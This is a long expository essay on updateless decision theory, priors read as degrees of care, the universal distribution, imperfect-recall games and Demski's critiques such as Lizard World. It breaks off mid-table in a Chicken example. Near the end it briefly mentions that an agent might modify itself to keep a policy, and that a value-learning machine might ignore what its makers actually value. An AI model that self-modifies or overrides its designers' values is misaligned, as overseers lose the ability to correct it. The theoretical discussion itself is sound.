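*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) compares the two tests with planning optimality in a small game. In one mental state, which can recur, the agent goes left with probability l, right with probability r, or straight on. In a second, it chooses X with probability x or Y with probability y. The value of its policy is 5lrx + ry.

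| Policy | Value | Passes causal test | Passes evidential test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always straight on, then X | 0 | Yes | No |
| Always right, then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Left or right with equal chances, then X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes |

Going straight on passes the causal test because the prize of 5 requires one left turn and one right turn, and changing a single choice can't produce both. An evidential agent can change what it does at every visit to the same mental state, so it sees that mixing left and right would be worth 1.25. But it can't improve on "always right, then Y" by changing its behaviour in only one of the two mental states. Every planning-optimal policy passes the evidential test, and every policy that does so also passes the causal test.

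According to *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024), if there is only one mental state, the policies that pass the evidential test are exactly the planning-optimal ones. The test therefore selects 2/3 for the driver. In the version with three exits, it rejects the two inferior policies that passed Aumann and colleagues' test.

### How hard the best policy is to find

An agent with perfect recall can find its best policy efficiently, in time that grows only as a power of the size of the game. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent with imperfect recall generally cannot, unless some widely held assumptions about computation are false. The value of a policy is a polynomial in the agent's probabilities, like the driver's 4p − 3p², and any polynomial can arise from some game of this kind. Finding the best policy is therefore as hard as maximising an arbitrary polynomial.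 Even deciding whether some policy reaches a given value is NP-hard, or at least as hard as a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. This remains true if the game has a single mental state and is only three moves deep.

Policies that pass the causal test are probably easier to find. At these policies, no small change in the probabilities produces a first-order improvement, so an agent can search for them by repeatedly adjusting its policy in the direction that raises its value fastest. In many familiar games, including the driver's and versions of Sleeping Beauty, finding an approximate one is in a class of problems that are unlikely to be NP-hard, though the general problem is among the hardest in that class. But deciding whether any policy that passes the test reaches a given value is again NP-hard. An agent that searches this way may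 settle on a poor policy and have no practical way to find out that a much better one exists.

The researchers are interested in these games partly because software can be in Beauty's position. Their examples are a driving assistant that may not store information about the person it helps, and a program that runs on many devices without sharing information between them. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to several players. Games between forgetful players may have no ordinary equilibrium. The local tests have an advantage here, because Lambert and colleagues prove that every finite game has an equilibrium if each player need only pass a test of the kind that Piccione and Rubinstein proposed for the driver.

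## Choosing the weights, and what remains of the objection to priors

The examples so far have specified the weights. The coins were fair and the crate was as likely to hold fresh fruit as spoiled, so weights of one half needed no defence. Outside an example, an agent has to get its weights from somewhere, and the old objection to priors applies again. A prior meant to express ignorance still contains information, nothing makes one prior correct, and two people can disagree without either making an error. Dai leaned towards interpreting the weights as how much the agent cares about each possible world, because he thought arbitrary weights were least problematic under that interpretation. That interpretation answers some of these three complaints better than others.

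### Information in the weights

Part (1) of the objection applies to weights that are supposed to express ignorance, but weights that measure care can reflect what the agent knows. A mother's preferences contain information about who her children are, and we don't consider that a flaw.

In the raven example, Carnap's prior gave 1/4 to the world with three black ravens and 1/12 to the world where only the third is not black. These weights are hard to defend as beliefs held in total ignorance, because they assume that ravens tend to be alike. If they instead measure how much an agent cares about each world, they describe someone who cares three times as much about what happens in the first world as in the second. That preference is odd, but it isn't presented as ignorance, so the objection no longer applies.

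The assumption about ravens still affects what this person does. After seeing two black ravens, she will risk up to $3 to win $1 on a bet that the third is black, just as she would if she believed that ravens resemble one another.

The caring reading also makes the appeal to evolution work, because inherited preferences, unlike inherited beliefs, don't need an earlier prior to justify them. People can like sweet food without showing that their taste for it evolved through a reliable process.

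### The universal distribution

The best-known proposal for a prior is the universal distribution, which goes back to work by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s. It turns the preference for simple explanations into numbers. Take a universal machine U, meaning a computer that can imitate any other if it gets the right instructions, and choose its program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A particular program p with ℓ(p) bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)). The weight of a world w is the chance of getting a program that produces it,

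m_U(w) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over every program p that makes U produce w. The machine stops reading once it has a complete program, so no program is the beginning of a longer one, and the weights can't add up to more than 1. They add up to less, because some programs never produce anything, but only the ratios between worlds affect decisions.

If the only short program for a world has 20 bits, the world's weight is about one in a million, and each additional bit halves it. *Probabilities are not the right concept* illustrates the appeal of this weighting with two hypotheses that fit every sunrise so far. The first is that the sun always rises, and the second is that it rises until a particular date and never again. A program for the second has to include the date. If that takes 30 extra bits, the second gets about a billionth of the weight of the first.

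Some preference for short programs is unavoidable. At most 1,000 programs can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more, so every program beyond some length must weigh less than that, and the same holds for any other threshold. But a prior could meet this requirement while favouring longer programs all the way up to a million bits. The requirement doesn't justify halving the weight with each additional bit or choosing one machine over another.

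The choice of machine is Dai's own objection to the universal distribution. Anyone who inspects the weights can work out which machine generated them, and he asks where that information came from. The usual answer is that the choice makes only a bounded difference. Let V be another universal machine. Some string of c bits makes U imitate V on whatever program follows, so every program for V has a counterpart for U that is c bits longer. Therefore

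m_U(w) ≥ 2^(−c) m_V(w).

If imitating U on V takes c′ bits, then m_U(w) is also at most 2^(c′) times m_V(w). Neither c nor c′ depends on the world, so two people who use different machines will agree if they share enough evidence.

The bound is reassuring only if it is small compared with the evidence available. If c is 100, about a dozen characters of text, the factor is more than 10^30. In the two-coin example, an agent that started at odds of 2^100 to 1 against the heads-leaning coin would need heads to lead by 172 before it took the bet that the first agent takes after one toss.

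Some decisions also have to be made before the evidence arrives. Matolcsi describes a machine whose language has "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot standing next door at this moment" built in, so that a world with Bigfoot next door has a very short program. A person who used that machine would correct their beliefs given unlimited evidence, but Matolcsi wants to know whether to go next door now.

An updateless agent also faces some problems in which evidence never corrects its weights. No-mega, for example, rewards agents that would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose that on machine U, the world with Omega takes 300 bits to describe and the world with No-mega takes 310. No-mega then has about a thousandth of Omega's weight, and the best policy is to pay. On machine V the lengths are swapped, and the best policy is to refuse. The machines' comparisons of the two worlds differ by only 20 bits, less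 than three characters of text, yet the agent's choice depends on the machine even after it has met Omega.

One could allow only simple or natural machines, but someone would have to decide which machines are natural, and measuring a machine's simplicity requires another machine. One commenter on Matolcsi's post strongly suspects that all "natural non-obnoxious" machines would give much the same answers after a lifetime of observations. That may be true, but it still depends on deciding which machines are natural. On the caring reading, choosing a machine means choosing which worlds to favour, and the theory offers no guidance on that choice, though no choice would be mistaken.

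### Three further problems

No algorithm can compute the universal distribution. Finding m_U(w) requires knowing which programs eventually produce w, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever do so. Matolcsi is not very troubled by this, since a standard that nobody can compute might still define a good prior.

He is more concerned that the distribution gives no weight to any world that a program can't produce. He recalls a puzzle of Dai's in which aliens who have proved trustworthy and benevolent say they have a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. No program can do this in general, so the universal distribution gives zero weight to the aliens' telling the truth, and no evidence can raise that weight. This is dogmatic if the weights are beliefs, and no more attractive if they are degrees of care, because the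 agent is then indifferent to everyone who lives in such a world.

Another problem arises when the distribution covers one person's observations instead of whole worlds. The laws of nature don't determine which person is observing, so the program must also specify a location. In a comment, Matolcsi suggests that it could locate him by defining temperature, finding the coldest spot in the history of the universe (as far as he knows, in a human laboratory), and counting the years and kilometres from there to where he is sitting. Someone whose location takes 20 fewer bits to specify than a stranger's gets about a million times as much weight. That would be a strange reason to expect to be that person, or to care about her a million times more.

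People could even manipulate weights based on description length. Matolcsi's later post *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026) considers a civilisation that builds the biggest obelisk of any civilisation, which makes its location easy to describe. If description length measured how real something was, the builders would have made themselves more real. An agent who uses it to measure how much they care about something can decline to care more about the builders, as Matolcsi does.

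An updateless agent can avoid part of this problem. Its prior covers worlds, and its policy applies wherever its mental state occurs, so it doesn't have to specify which occurrence it is. But if a world goes on forever, the agent can't give equal weight to every moment in it, so it also needs weights within worlds.

Matolcsi credits the last of these problems to the researcher Paul Christiano and others. Humanity seems to be living through an unusual millennium, in which it may spread to many planets or die out. Only a tiny fraction of the universe's usable energy goes into biological minds at such a time. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a later civilisation spends a billionth of its resources simulating minds that believe they are living at such a time. Matolcsi argues that the simulated minds would still vastly outweigh the real ones. The simulators could also put copies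 of a particular decision-maker where a short program would find them, and control what the copies saw next. A person who used the universal distribution to predict the results of an important choice would then get predictions that the simulators had shaped.

This argument relies on guesses about what distant civilisations can do and want. One commenter also doubts that the shortest program for someone's observations would consist of a world and a location, since there are many clever programs that nobody has thought of.

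Choosing a policy limits how much simulators can influence a person by making copies of her. The simulated and unsimulated versions of her are in the same mental state, so her choice takes effect in both places. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 equally weighted versions are simulated, and an action gives each of them 1 but takes 10,000 from the unsimulated version. Nearly every version would benefit, yet the policy of taking the action loses 9,001 in total. Simulators could still influence her by offering the copies enough to outweigh what is at stake outside, but not just by making more copies with little at stake.

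### Leaving the choice to moral philosophy

Part (2) of the objection was that nothing makes one prior correct. In the comments on his 2009 post, Dai says that on the caring reading, rationality plays no role in choosing the initial weights. Choosing them is a question for moral philosophy, as choosing a utility function already is. Nobody expects a proof that one utility function is correct for everybody, so on this reading the lack of a uniquely correct prior is no longer a problem.

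Someone still has to choose the weights. A commenter asked how there could be arguments about what a person's preferences should be, since arguments start from preferences. Dai answered that he didn't know what many of his own preferences should be, and that he saw no way to find out except by listening to arguments. He conceded that such arguments are generally much weaker than the arguments about rationality. He had this difficulty in mind when he said that the caring reading adds another hard problem to those already grouped under "values".

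The reason for preferring simplicity, for example, can be lost when the preference is transferred from beliefs to values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the complaint that a person's moral judgements may not fit any compact principle. He accepts that simpler models tend to be a better guide to the truth in empirical matters, but asks, "Why would we import map-making norms into a domain with no territory?", because he has already assumed that there are no truths in ethics.

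Carlsmith is discussing whether our values need a simple description, but his question also applies to the slightly different issue of whether we should value simple worlds. People trust simple hypotheses because they expect them to be true more often. If no weighting of worlds can be true, that reason for favouring simple worlds disappears, and only the preference is left. Matolcsi trained as a mathematician and finds simplicity beautiful, but says it doesn't feel special among the things he cares about.

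A commenter on Matolcsi's first post disputes the inference that if the weights are arbitrary, they must express how much one cares about each world. The commenter expects the sun to rise tomorrow because the norms behind induction seem intuitively right, not because of any special concern for worlds where it rises. Neither the norms nor the concern is objective, but that doesn't make them the same.

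This seems right, and it weakens Dai's argument. Subjective Bayesians already permit any coherent prior and still call it belief, so they tolerate as much arbitrariness as he does. The caring reading has an advantage over theirs only if beliefs need a better justification than "this is where I happen to start" and preferences don't. Many people assume that beliefs and preferences differ in this way, but nothing in decision theory establishes it.

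Some commenters hoped to find objective weights. One was encouraged that quantum mechanics supplies weights for the branches within a quantum world, but admitted they had never seen anyone try to explain how to weight a quantum world against one with different physics.

An agent can still be wrong about its own weights. Matolcsi treats his present intuitions as an approximation of what he would value after long reflection with better advice. Until then he mostly tries to keep his options open, and he relies on the intuitions only when he can't avoid an irreversible choice. The values he would reach are a standard that his current weights can fail to meet, but not necessarily one he shares with anyone else, since two people could reflect indefinitely and still disagree.

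### Bigfoot in the next room

The caring reading accepts part (3) outright. The two agents who drew different conclusions from the same coin toss started with weights of 0.5 and 0.2 for the heads-leaning coin. If those weights measure care, the second agent cares four times as much about what happens in worlds with the other coin as in worlds with the heads-leaning one. The two agents disagree as donors to different charities do, and neither has to explain why the other is mistaken.

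But it seems they could check which coin came out of the drawer. Matolcsi gives a harder case. If somebody told him there was a 50% chance that Bigfoot was standing in the next room, he would think the figure must be wrong in some important sense, not a matter of taste like preferring vanilla to chocolate ice cream. He has looked into many rooms without finding Bigfoot, and he has read about other people who didn't find it either.

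Garrabrant's distinction between terminal and instrumental beliefs applies to most people who might say such a thing. If the speaker has had similar experiences and shares the usual preference for simple explanations, 50% doesn't follow from his own weights, so he has made a mistake by his own standards. A commenter adds that the speaker may use "50–50" to mean only that something will happen or won't, or may have a history of magical thinking. Either would be a reason to ignore the figure without examining anyone's prior.

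The remaining case is a person who reasons perfectly from unusual weights, perhaps because he uses the machine with Bigfoot built into its language. On the caring reading, we can say that he cares about different worlds and that we find his concerns bizarre, but not that he is wrong. Matolcsi wanted a stronger response to this case.

He could get more by defining the correct probability as whatever the universal distribution implies, but he rejects this because of the problems with computability, the choice of machine and simulators. Another commenter gives a further reason to reject it. Suppose someone sees the first 1,000 binary digits of π without recognising them and has to predict the next one. An ideal predictor would be nearly certain of the answer, but a person who says 50–50 has not made the kind of mistake the believer in Bigfoot has. The commenter thinks we should compare the Bigfoot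 estimate with what is in the room, not with what an ideal predictor would say.

That is the natural answer if there is only one room. In Dai's version of the caring reading, every possible world is real, so Bigfoot is in some of the rooms the speaker might be standing next to. He can open the door to learn which kind of world he is in, and if the room is empty, he follows his policy for that case. Nothing he finds shows that his 50% was inaccurate, because it was not an estimate of how often the room would be occupied.

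In practice, evidence limits how many factual disputes turn into disputes about values. The two coin agents agree about the bet once heads lead by four, whatever their weights mean. Treating weights as values matters most where evidence is scarce or can't distinguish the hypotheses, such as whether we are in a simulation. People who disagree about facts can look for more evidence, but if their weights express different values, they can only try to persuade each other or compromise.

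### Caring only about worlds where one wins

A commenter on Dai's post concluded that if the weights measure how much an agent cares about each world, a creationist and an atheist differ only in taste. The commenter found a world with God in it more pleasant, and asked why anybody would endorse the worlds of science, where horrible things such as his own death can happen, instead of adopting a "wishful thinking" prior on which everything works out.

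Dai replied that people can't choose the weights at will. The commenter presumably cares about other worlds too and wants them to go well. He doesn't switch to wishful weights for the same reason he doesn't change his utility function to give everything infinite utility.

An agent has to judge any switch to new weights by the weights it already has. Suppose a woman gives a weight of one in a million to worlds where a $2 lottery ticket wins $1 million. By her weights the ticket is worth $1, so she doesn't buy it. If she changed that weight to 1/2, she would spend all her savings on tickets. By her present weights, this would lose half of her savings on average, so she has no reason to change the weight.

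The commenter still asked why he should spend his energy on difficult worlds when there are infinitely many where he wins without trying. There are also worlds where a person's success depends on how much of his skin is covered in red body paint, and "anti-inductive" worlds where patterns tend to break. His old reason for ignoring all these was that decisions based on favouring simplicity had mostly turned out well, which he attributed to the real world being simple.

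Dai suggested that wishful thinkers miscalculate what their own weights imply, because evolution built brains that get a reward for expecting good things even when the expectation comes from faulty reasoning. He doubted that people start with wishful weights and need arguments to give them up. As a test, he asked what people would do if somebody gave them a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real and that they have to decide which ones to care about. If they would carry on much as before rather than put all their money into lottery tickets, they already care more about simple worlds. The commenter called this a good point.

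It is a good answer to the charge that the caring reading encourages recklessness, but it is less convincing as evidence that people care in this way. Someone who has always believed that the world is simple might also carry on as before, out of habit or because part of her still didn't accept the argument.

It also leaves open why favouring simplicity has worked. The commenter returned to this point, saying that he had tried wishful thinking when he was younger and it had failed. All his memories were of a world that behaved as a preference for simplicity would predict, and he took this as evidence about which world he was in. Someone else in the thread asked about the coins he had tossed, which had landed heads about half the time. Both examples raise the question of whether such regularities mean anything if the weights only express how much an agent cares about each world.

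The sun may or may not rise on each of the next ten days, which gives 1,024 possible sequences. It rises every day in only one of them. A person who weighted the sequences equally would have no reason to expect that one. Someone who favours simple worlds gives it most of her weight and plans for it. If the sun does rise on all ten days, her weights explain why she was prepared, but not why the sun rose or why she isn't one of the counterparts who made the same plans in worlds where it didn't.

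A defender of the caring reading can refuse the second question, because calling her lucky assumes some measure of which experiences are likely, and on this reading the only measure is how much she cares. This reply is consistent, but the caring reading then describes a preference for worlds in which induction succeeds and doesn't explain why it succeeds.

The belief reading does somewhat better because it can explain past success in a way the other reading cannot. If one world is real and it is simple, its simplicity explains why favouring simplicity has worked. But a world that is simple only until tomorrow would fit the same memories, so someone who expects the pattern to continue is relying on her prior again, and the belief reading gives her no better proof that the pattern will last.

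### Matolcsi's alternative

Matolcsi ends up accepting that the weights are subjective. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, he proposes Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care (OSAC). Instead of one prior, the agent has many weightings of worlds and of moments within them, and it gives each a share of its concern. The value it can get from each weighting is capped at that share. In his example, 2% of the agent's concern goes to a weighting that covers all of space and time, with a small discount for later periods. Filling the universe with joy would earn the full 2%, and discovering that there are a hundred times as many stars wouldn't raise this to 200%.

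He thinks it is "cheating" to begin with a prior that favours only mathematically simple worlds. Nobody would come up with such a prior without any experience of the world. People favour it because they have already seen physics succeed, so they have used their evidence to choose it. He imagines a voice from a burning bush that says this is the most just of all worlds, full of spirits and miracles, and gives a good explanation of why it contains evil. It would be unreasonable to dismiss the voice just because one had already settled on simple worlds.

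Matolcsi therefore gives simple worlds only about 0.1% of his initial concern. The rest goes to worlds such as the most dramatic, the best and the worst. An agent with these weights can still use scientific evidence, because it chooses a policy, and what it does under that policy can depend on what it sees. When a commenter asked what "updating" could mean here, Matolcsi gave the example of a policy to get a sword if you have seen a lot of dragons and not otherwise. A person who cares about worlds with dragons also follows this policy, so she doesn't get a sword if she has seen no dragons.

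He estimates how far observation shifts his concern. He sees a world that looks as if simple laws govern it, so he can directly affect the simple worlds, which started with 0.1% of his concern. He might also affect the other worlds, for example if a god in the most dramatic world had some reason to create people in a simple-looking one. He gives this kind of story a weight of 0.1%, then divides it by four because it is contrived. The other worlds therefore contribute 99.9% × 0.1% × 1/4, or about 0.025%, a fifth of the 0.125% total. He reduces this share from a fifth to a tenth because he seems to live at an important time for simple worlds in particular, and then to about 1% because he has little idea how to help the others.

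The calculation shows how a person with extravagant concerns could still behave like a scientist, but it relies heavily on the second 0.1%. One commenter asked why that figure should be related to the first. Matolcsi answered that both reflect how strange it is to attach special value to simple physics. But someone who thought a dramatic world would very probably look ordinary until its climax might choose 10%. That would raise the other worlds' share of the influence from 20% to 96%, before Matolcsi's later reductions.

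The same freedom appears in a problem about physics. Suppose two theories, A and B, seem equally convincing, and both imply a million worlds, each with a different value of some constant. Life can exist in all of these worlds if A is true, but in only one if B is true, and B doesn't specify which. We are alive and measure the constant as 343,551. A rule that counts observers the way thirders count wakings gives B a probability of about one in a million, which Matolcsi thinks is too low.

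In one version of his answer, he considers the average life in the inhabited worlds of both theories together, of A alone and of B alone, and weights these three averages 10 to 1 to 1. Nearly all the inhabited worlds in the combined average belong to A, so B gets one twelfth of his influence, or 8.3%, and he bets accordingly. With weights of 10 to 5 to 5, B would get 25%. If he used only the combined average, B would get one in a million again.

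Matolcsi says the numbers are made up and that 8.3% sounds about right to him. He also warns that he can invent weights for each dilemma until he gets the answer he wanted. His general rule is to give less weight to narrower and weirder weightings, but he decides what counts as weird. A believer in Bigfoot could follow the same rule with a different sense of weirdness. The theory started from the intuition that 50% must be wrong, but it provides no standard that would show the believer to be wrong.

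### What repeated mental states contribute

Two different arguments support the caring reading, and it helps to see how little one of them has to do with forgetting.

The absent-minded driver's problem contains only one possible world, apart from the results of his own randomising, so there are no weights on worlds to interpret. Sleeping Beauty's problem contains two worlds, but her repeated wakings only raise the question of how to count occurrences within a world. The answer to that question would be the same whether her weight of 1/2 on heads was a belief or a degree of care.

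Repeated mental states make it harder to read a weight as a belief about which world I am in, one of Dai's four readings, because "where am I?" may have no single answer that suits every decision. They also weaken the argument from undominated policies for having weights at all. Neither point is a reason to read weights as measures of care rather than keep the ordinary belief that one world is actual.

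Counterfactual mugging comes closer, because care easily explains why the tails world should still count. Even so, someone could pay Omega and regard the weight on tails as an old belief she has decided to keep acting on. Matolcsi himself says he isn't sure that reading probabilities as care follows from updateless decision theory, and had thought of them as separate questions. They also separate in the other direction, since Fallenstein's indifferent agent treats its weights as care but drops the worlds it isn't in, so it generally acts like a Bayesian.

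Dai thought the arbitrariness of priors was a reason to consider the caring reading even for an agent that never forgets, has no copies and meets nobody who predicts it. This argument applies to anyone with a prior, including the two people betting on a coin from a drawer. A subjective Bayesian can resist it more easily than the other arguments, by saying that beliefs, like values, are allowed to be arbitrary.

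## What happens when the weights are bad

An agent that updates can start from poor weights and still do well in the end. As Sterkenburg and de Heide note, its choice of prior does not matter too much as data come in. An updateless agent is only partly protected from poor weights. Its policy can respond to evidence, but it keeps its original weights on worlds that the evidence has ruled out. Those worlds can still influence its choices, as with No-mega, the being that rewards agents for refusing Omega.

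### Paying Omega every week

Abram Demski's essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) illustrates this by repeating the counterfactual mugging. Omega asks for $100 because of how a coin landed, and the agent pays, as UDT recommends. A week later, Omega asks for another $100 and explains that it is using the same toss. It will ask again every week forever. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 in every week for which it predicted a payment. Demski's Omega asks after tails, but the table follows Dai's version, in which Omega asks after heads.

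| Weeks of paying | Total lost after heads | Total gained after tails | Average, judged before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| 2 | $200 | $20,000 | $9,900 |
| 3 | $300 | $30,000 | $14,850 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $100,000 | $49,500 |
| 52 | $5,200 | $520,000 | $257,400 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $495,000 |

The agent experiences only the outcomes in the second column, but the original argument for paying applies in every row. Demski assumes that each dollar is worth the same to the agent and that later weeks count for slightly less, which keeps the sum over infinitely many weeks finite. Each week then contributes separately to the policy's value, and each week's possible gain is a hundred times the possible loss. The agent learns nothing relevant after the first week, because it already knew then how the coin had landed. Policies of paying in some weeks and refusing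 in others have values between those of always paying and always refusing.

Demski suspects that by the hundredth week many people would feel foolish for giving up so much for a world that never existed. He asks anyone who would still pay happily to imagine that Omega uses a binary digit of π instead of a coin. Several readers of the essay were not persuaded. One said the repeated game was much like a single visit in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Another would pay if Omega used a coin but not if it used the digit, because a world with a different digit would conflict with everything else. Demski later conceded that the example mostly persuades people who already share the intuition. Repetition raises the stakes in both worlds in the same proportion, so someone who objects in week 100 probably had reason to object in week 1.

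### Lizard World

In Demski's other, more troubling example, the inhabitants of Lizard World value updating for its own sake. They richly reward any agent whose policy matches an updating agent's everywhere except in its response to the lizards' own offer. Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 50% each on Lizard World and Earth, then finds itself on Earth, where there are no such lizards, and meets Omega. It refuses to pay if the lizards' reward is larger than what it stands to gain from Omega.

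The weight can be much smaller than 50%. A policy of paying Omega once gains $4,950 on average on Earth. If Lizard World has weight ε and the lizards offer R dollars, refusing is the better policy when

εR > (1 − ε) × 4,950.

At a weight of 50%, the lizards need to offer more than $4,950. At one in a thousand they need about $4.9 million, and at one in a million about $5 billion. An agent must start with a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and broad priors such as the universal distribution give some weight to many strange worlds. People who say that UDT pays Omega are assuming that nothing else in the prior affects the choice, which Demski considers a large assumption.

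One reader objected that worlds punishing updating might cancel out worlds rewarding it. Demski agreed that he had overstated his case, but still thought it unlikely that everything would cancel. He expected that in many situations such worlds would influence an agent with a broad prior more than its knowledge of its own surroundings would.

Another reader replied that updating agents have a similar problem. If an agent gives a high weight to a god who never intervenes in the world but rewards people after death for not eating apples, it will go without apples all its life, and updating won't help. The reader suggested that a reasonable prior would give little weight to such gods, and that the same remedy should work for UDT.

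Demski accepts the comparison but thinks UDT is worse off. Most strange hypotheses make some prediction about what the agent will see, so an updating agent can discover they are wrong. Suppose a strange world starts with a weight of 1/1,000, and each day's weather is half as probable there as in the ordinary world. After ten days, an updating agent gives the strange world a probability of about one in a million, while a UDT agent still weights outcomes there by 1/1,000. A preference for simplicity doesn't reliably exclude such worlds, because the lizards can reward updating in many worlds at once, and describing them doesn't require singling out Earth. Demski adds that if utility has an upper limit, spreading the rewards so widely may leave less at stake on Earth.

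Any agent with a prior has a problem with hypotheses that no evidence can test, such as the god who cares about apples. The problem specific to UDT comes from hypotheses that the agent has already refuted.

### Locking in a mistake

Cole Wyeth makes a more general criticism in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025). He writes that "priors are just mistaken beliefs" unless they capture something about reality, and an agent that acts on sufficiently mistaken beliefs may never discover that they are wrong. He isn't very worried about ordinary Bayesians, because he expects those with reasonable priors to end up agreeing in practice, but an updateless agent can't rely on that.

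The danger depends on how far back the agent goes to judge its policies. Wyeth talked to UDT theorists for a week and found that they disagreed about this. The most demanding answer is to go back to before the agent existed, in case somebody examined its design when deciding whether to create it. The agent would then know only what pure reason can establish about the universe.

An agent using Dai's version of UDT also keeps acting on its early opinions about mathematics. Wyeth objects that it could then follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about math. For example, suppose an agent starts out 90% confident that 91 is prime, because it hasn't tried dividing by 7. It then learns that 7 × 13 = 91. A predictor asks it for $100 and explains that, if 91 had been prime, the predictor would have given $1,000 to an agent that would pay when 91 isn't prime. By the agent's original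 weights, a policy of paying is worth 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 100 = $890. So the agent pays, and will pay again whenever the predictor asks, for the sake of a case it now knows is impossible.

However, most mathematical errors would not do this kind of damage. In reply to Demski, Vladimir Slepnev described two envelopes, one containing $100 and the other costing $10,000 to open. A long calculation reveals which is which. A UDT agent does the calculation and opens the right envelope if it has time, and otherwise opens neither. Its initial ignorance is harmless because "calculate first, then open" was among its available policies from the start. Similarly, the agent that once thought 91 was prime will bet correctly on 91 after finding the factors. The old error matters only in deals like the predictor's, where the choice in one case affects the payoff in another.

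### Whether a care can be a mistake

If the weights measure how much the agent cares about each world, they don't describe anything, so Wyeth can't call them mistaken beliefs. An agent that refuses Omega because of the lizards knows where it lives. It gives up something on Earth for a reward in Lizard World because it cares how things go there.

In Demski's essay, an imaginary Bayesian defends UDT along similar lines, saying that it departs from the locally best choice only for a good reason. Demski answers that a reason supplied by the prior may not be a good one. On the caring reading, the Bayesian seems to be right, provided that the weights really reflect what the agent cares about.

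That condition is hard for people to meet. Someone who adopts the universal distribution and then finds that it requires her to turn down Omega because of some lizards may well conclude that she never cared about lizards that much, and that her weights didn't match her concerns. In Garrabrant's terms, those weights were instrumental, and she can correct them without admitting that her terminal weights were wrong.

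Demski gives a related argument in the dialogue. Suppose the designers of a machine know exactly what people value but have narrowed the human prior down to two candidates. They can't tell which is right, although the machine could. If the machine averages the two forever, the result may be catastrophic by the standards of the correct one. The designers would want the machine to find out which is correct and use it. Demski thinks people are in the same position, since they are still working out which prior they endorse, and should be able to revise their weights as they do.

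Reading the weights as degrees of caring helps less with mathematics. To justify paying the predictor, the agent would have to care nine times as much about cases where 91 is prime as about cases where it is not. Garrabrant kept ordinary probabilities for mathematics, so he could still call the 90% weight on 91 being prime a mistake. A review posted under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* similarly recommends that agents keep their priors about physics but learn about logic.

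### Puppies and rainbows

An agent that can be unsure what it cares about needs some way to learn, and it isn't obvious how an agent that never updates could do that. Slepnev's answer, as with the envelopes, is that a fixed policy can prescribe different actions for different evidence. Demski restates this with a machine whose makers value either puppies or rainbows but don't yet know which. They give each possibility a weight of 1/2. The machine will be able to tell which is right within three seconds of starting up. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Any other outcome is worth nothing.

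The first column of values in this table supports Slepnev. The best policy is to find out what people value and make it, so an agent that never changes its prior does exactly what its makers hoped.

| Policy | Value if only the actual world matters | Value if both worlds matter |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people in that world value | 95 | 95 |
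| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

The second column comes from *Geometric UDT* and assumes what Demski calls "nosy neighbors". These are hypotheses about human values under which people care about other possible worlds as well as their own. If people value puppies, they also want puppies in the world where people value rainbows, and if they value rainbows, they also want rainbows in the puppy world. The best policy is then to always make rainbows, with a value of 100, and the machine makes them even after learning that its makers love puppies. Demski doesn't want to exclude such hypotheses, because human values may be nosy. For example, someone can care about what happens in an abstract mathematical system, and mathematics contains good models of other worlds.

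A commenter thought that rainbows were the right answer. They reasoned that if it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which world is real, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed, but only if an even split between puppies and rainbows is the best description of what people want. If people have true values that they haven't yet identified, always making rainbows risks a disaster that the machine could have avoided.

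The disagreement is sharper on the caring reading. If an agent's weights are its final values, it has nothing left to learn about what it values, so it should make rainbows. It has a reason to protect the puppies only if it could be wrong about its values.

### Starting later

The simplest remedy is a better-informed prior. A reply in the discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* recommends that an agent update on everything it learned before becoming updateless, and use the result as its prior from then on. Wyeth considers a similar starting point, when the agent comes into existence or shortly afterwards, once it knows some basic facts about the universe. The agent could commit to a policy then, but it probably can't think through every possible deal that quickly. UDT lets it work out later what it would have committed to.

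An agent that starts from the beliefs it has after learning that it is on Earth can disregard Lizard World. But it also refuses any deal that depends on something it learned before the starting date. If it saw Omega's coin land heads the day before that date, it won't pay, although paying was worth $4,950 by the weights it had the day before it saw the coin. Someone also has to choose the starting date, and any mistakes in the prior on that date will stay there.

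Under a principle Demski calls Eventual Learning, an updateless agent acts on out-of-date beliefs, but the date of those beliefs advances without limit, so every fact eventually affects the weights. With a lag of ten weeks, the agent in the repeated mugging pays $1,000 in total and then stops. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, the agent would go on paying, because its ten-week-old beliefs would never include the latest toss.

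Stopping gives up $4,950 a week on average, judged from before the toss. An agent that foresaw this would have an incentive to modify itself to keep paying. Demski, who doesn't fully endorse Eventual Learning, replied in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that UDT agents would avoid modifying themselves either. He thought an agent with a broad prior would probably modify itself out of ignorance. He and his colleagues have since sketched basic results about when agents preserve their properties over time, covering several versions of UDT.

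### Open-minded updatelessness

An agent's prior may also be bad because it leaves out a relevant possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider agents that have never thought of such a possibility, rather than agents that give it a low weight. When such an agent becomes aware of the possibility, it works out what prior it now thinks it should have started with. It then follows the best policy under that prior, among those consistent with its past actions.

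The example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each must dare or swerve. Alice's opponent moves first, after predicting her policy perfectly. A normal opponent swerves if he predicts that Alice would dare even after he dared, while a reckless one dares whatever her policy is.

| Alice's policy | Against a normal opponent | Against a reckless opponent |
|---|---|---|
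| Always dare | 0 | −10 |
| Swerve if he dares | −1 | −1 |

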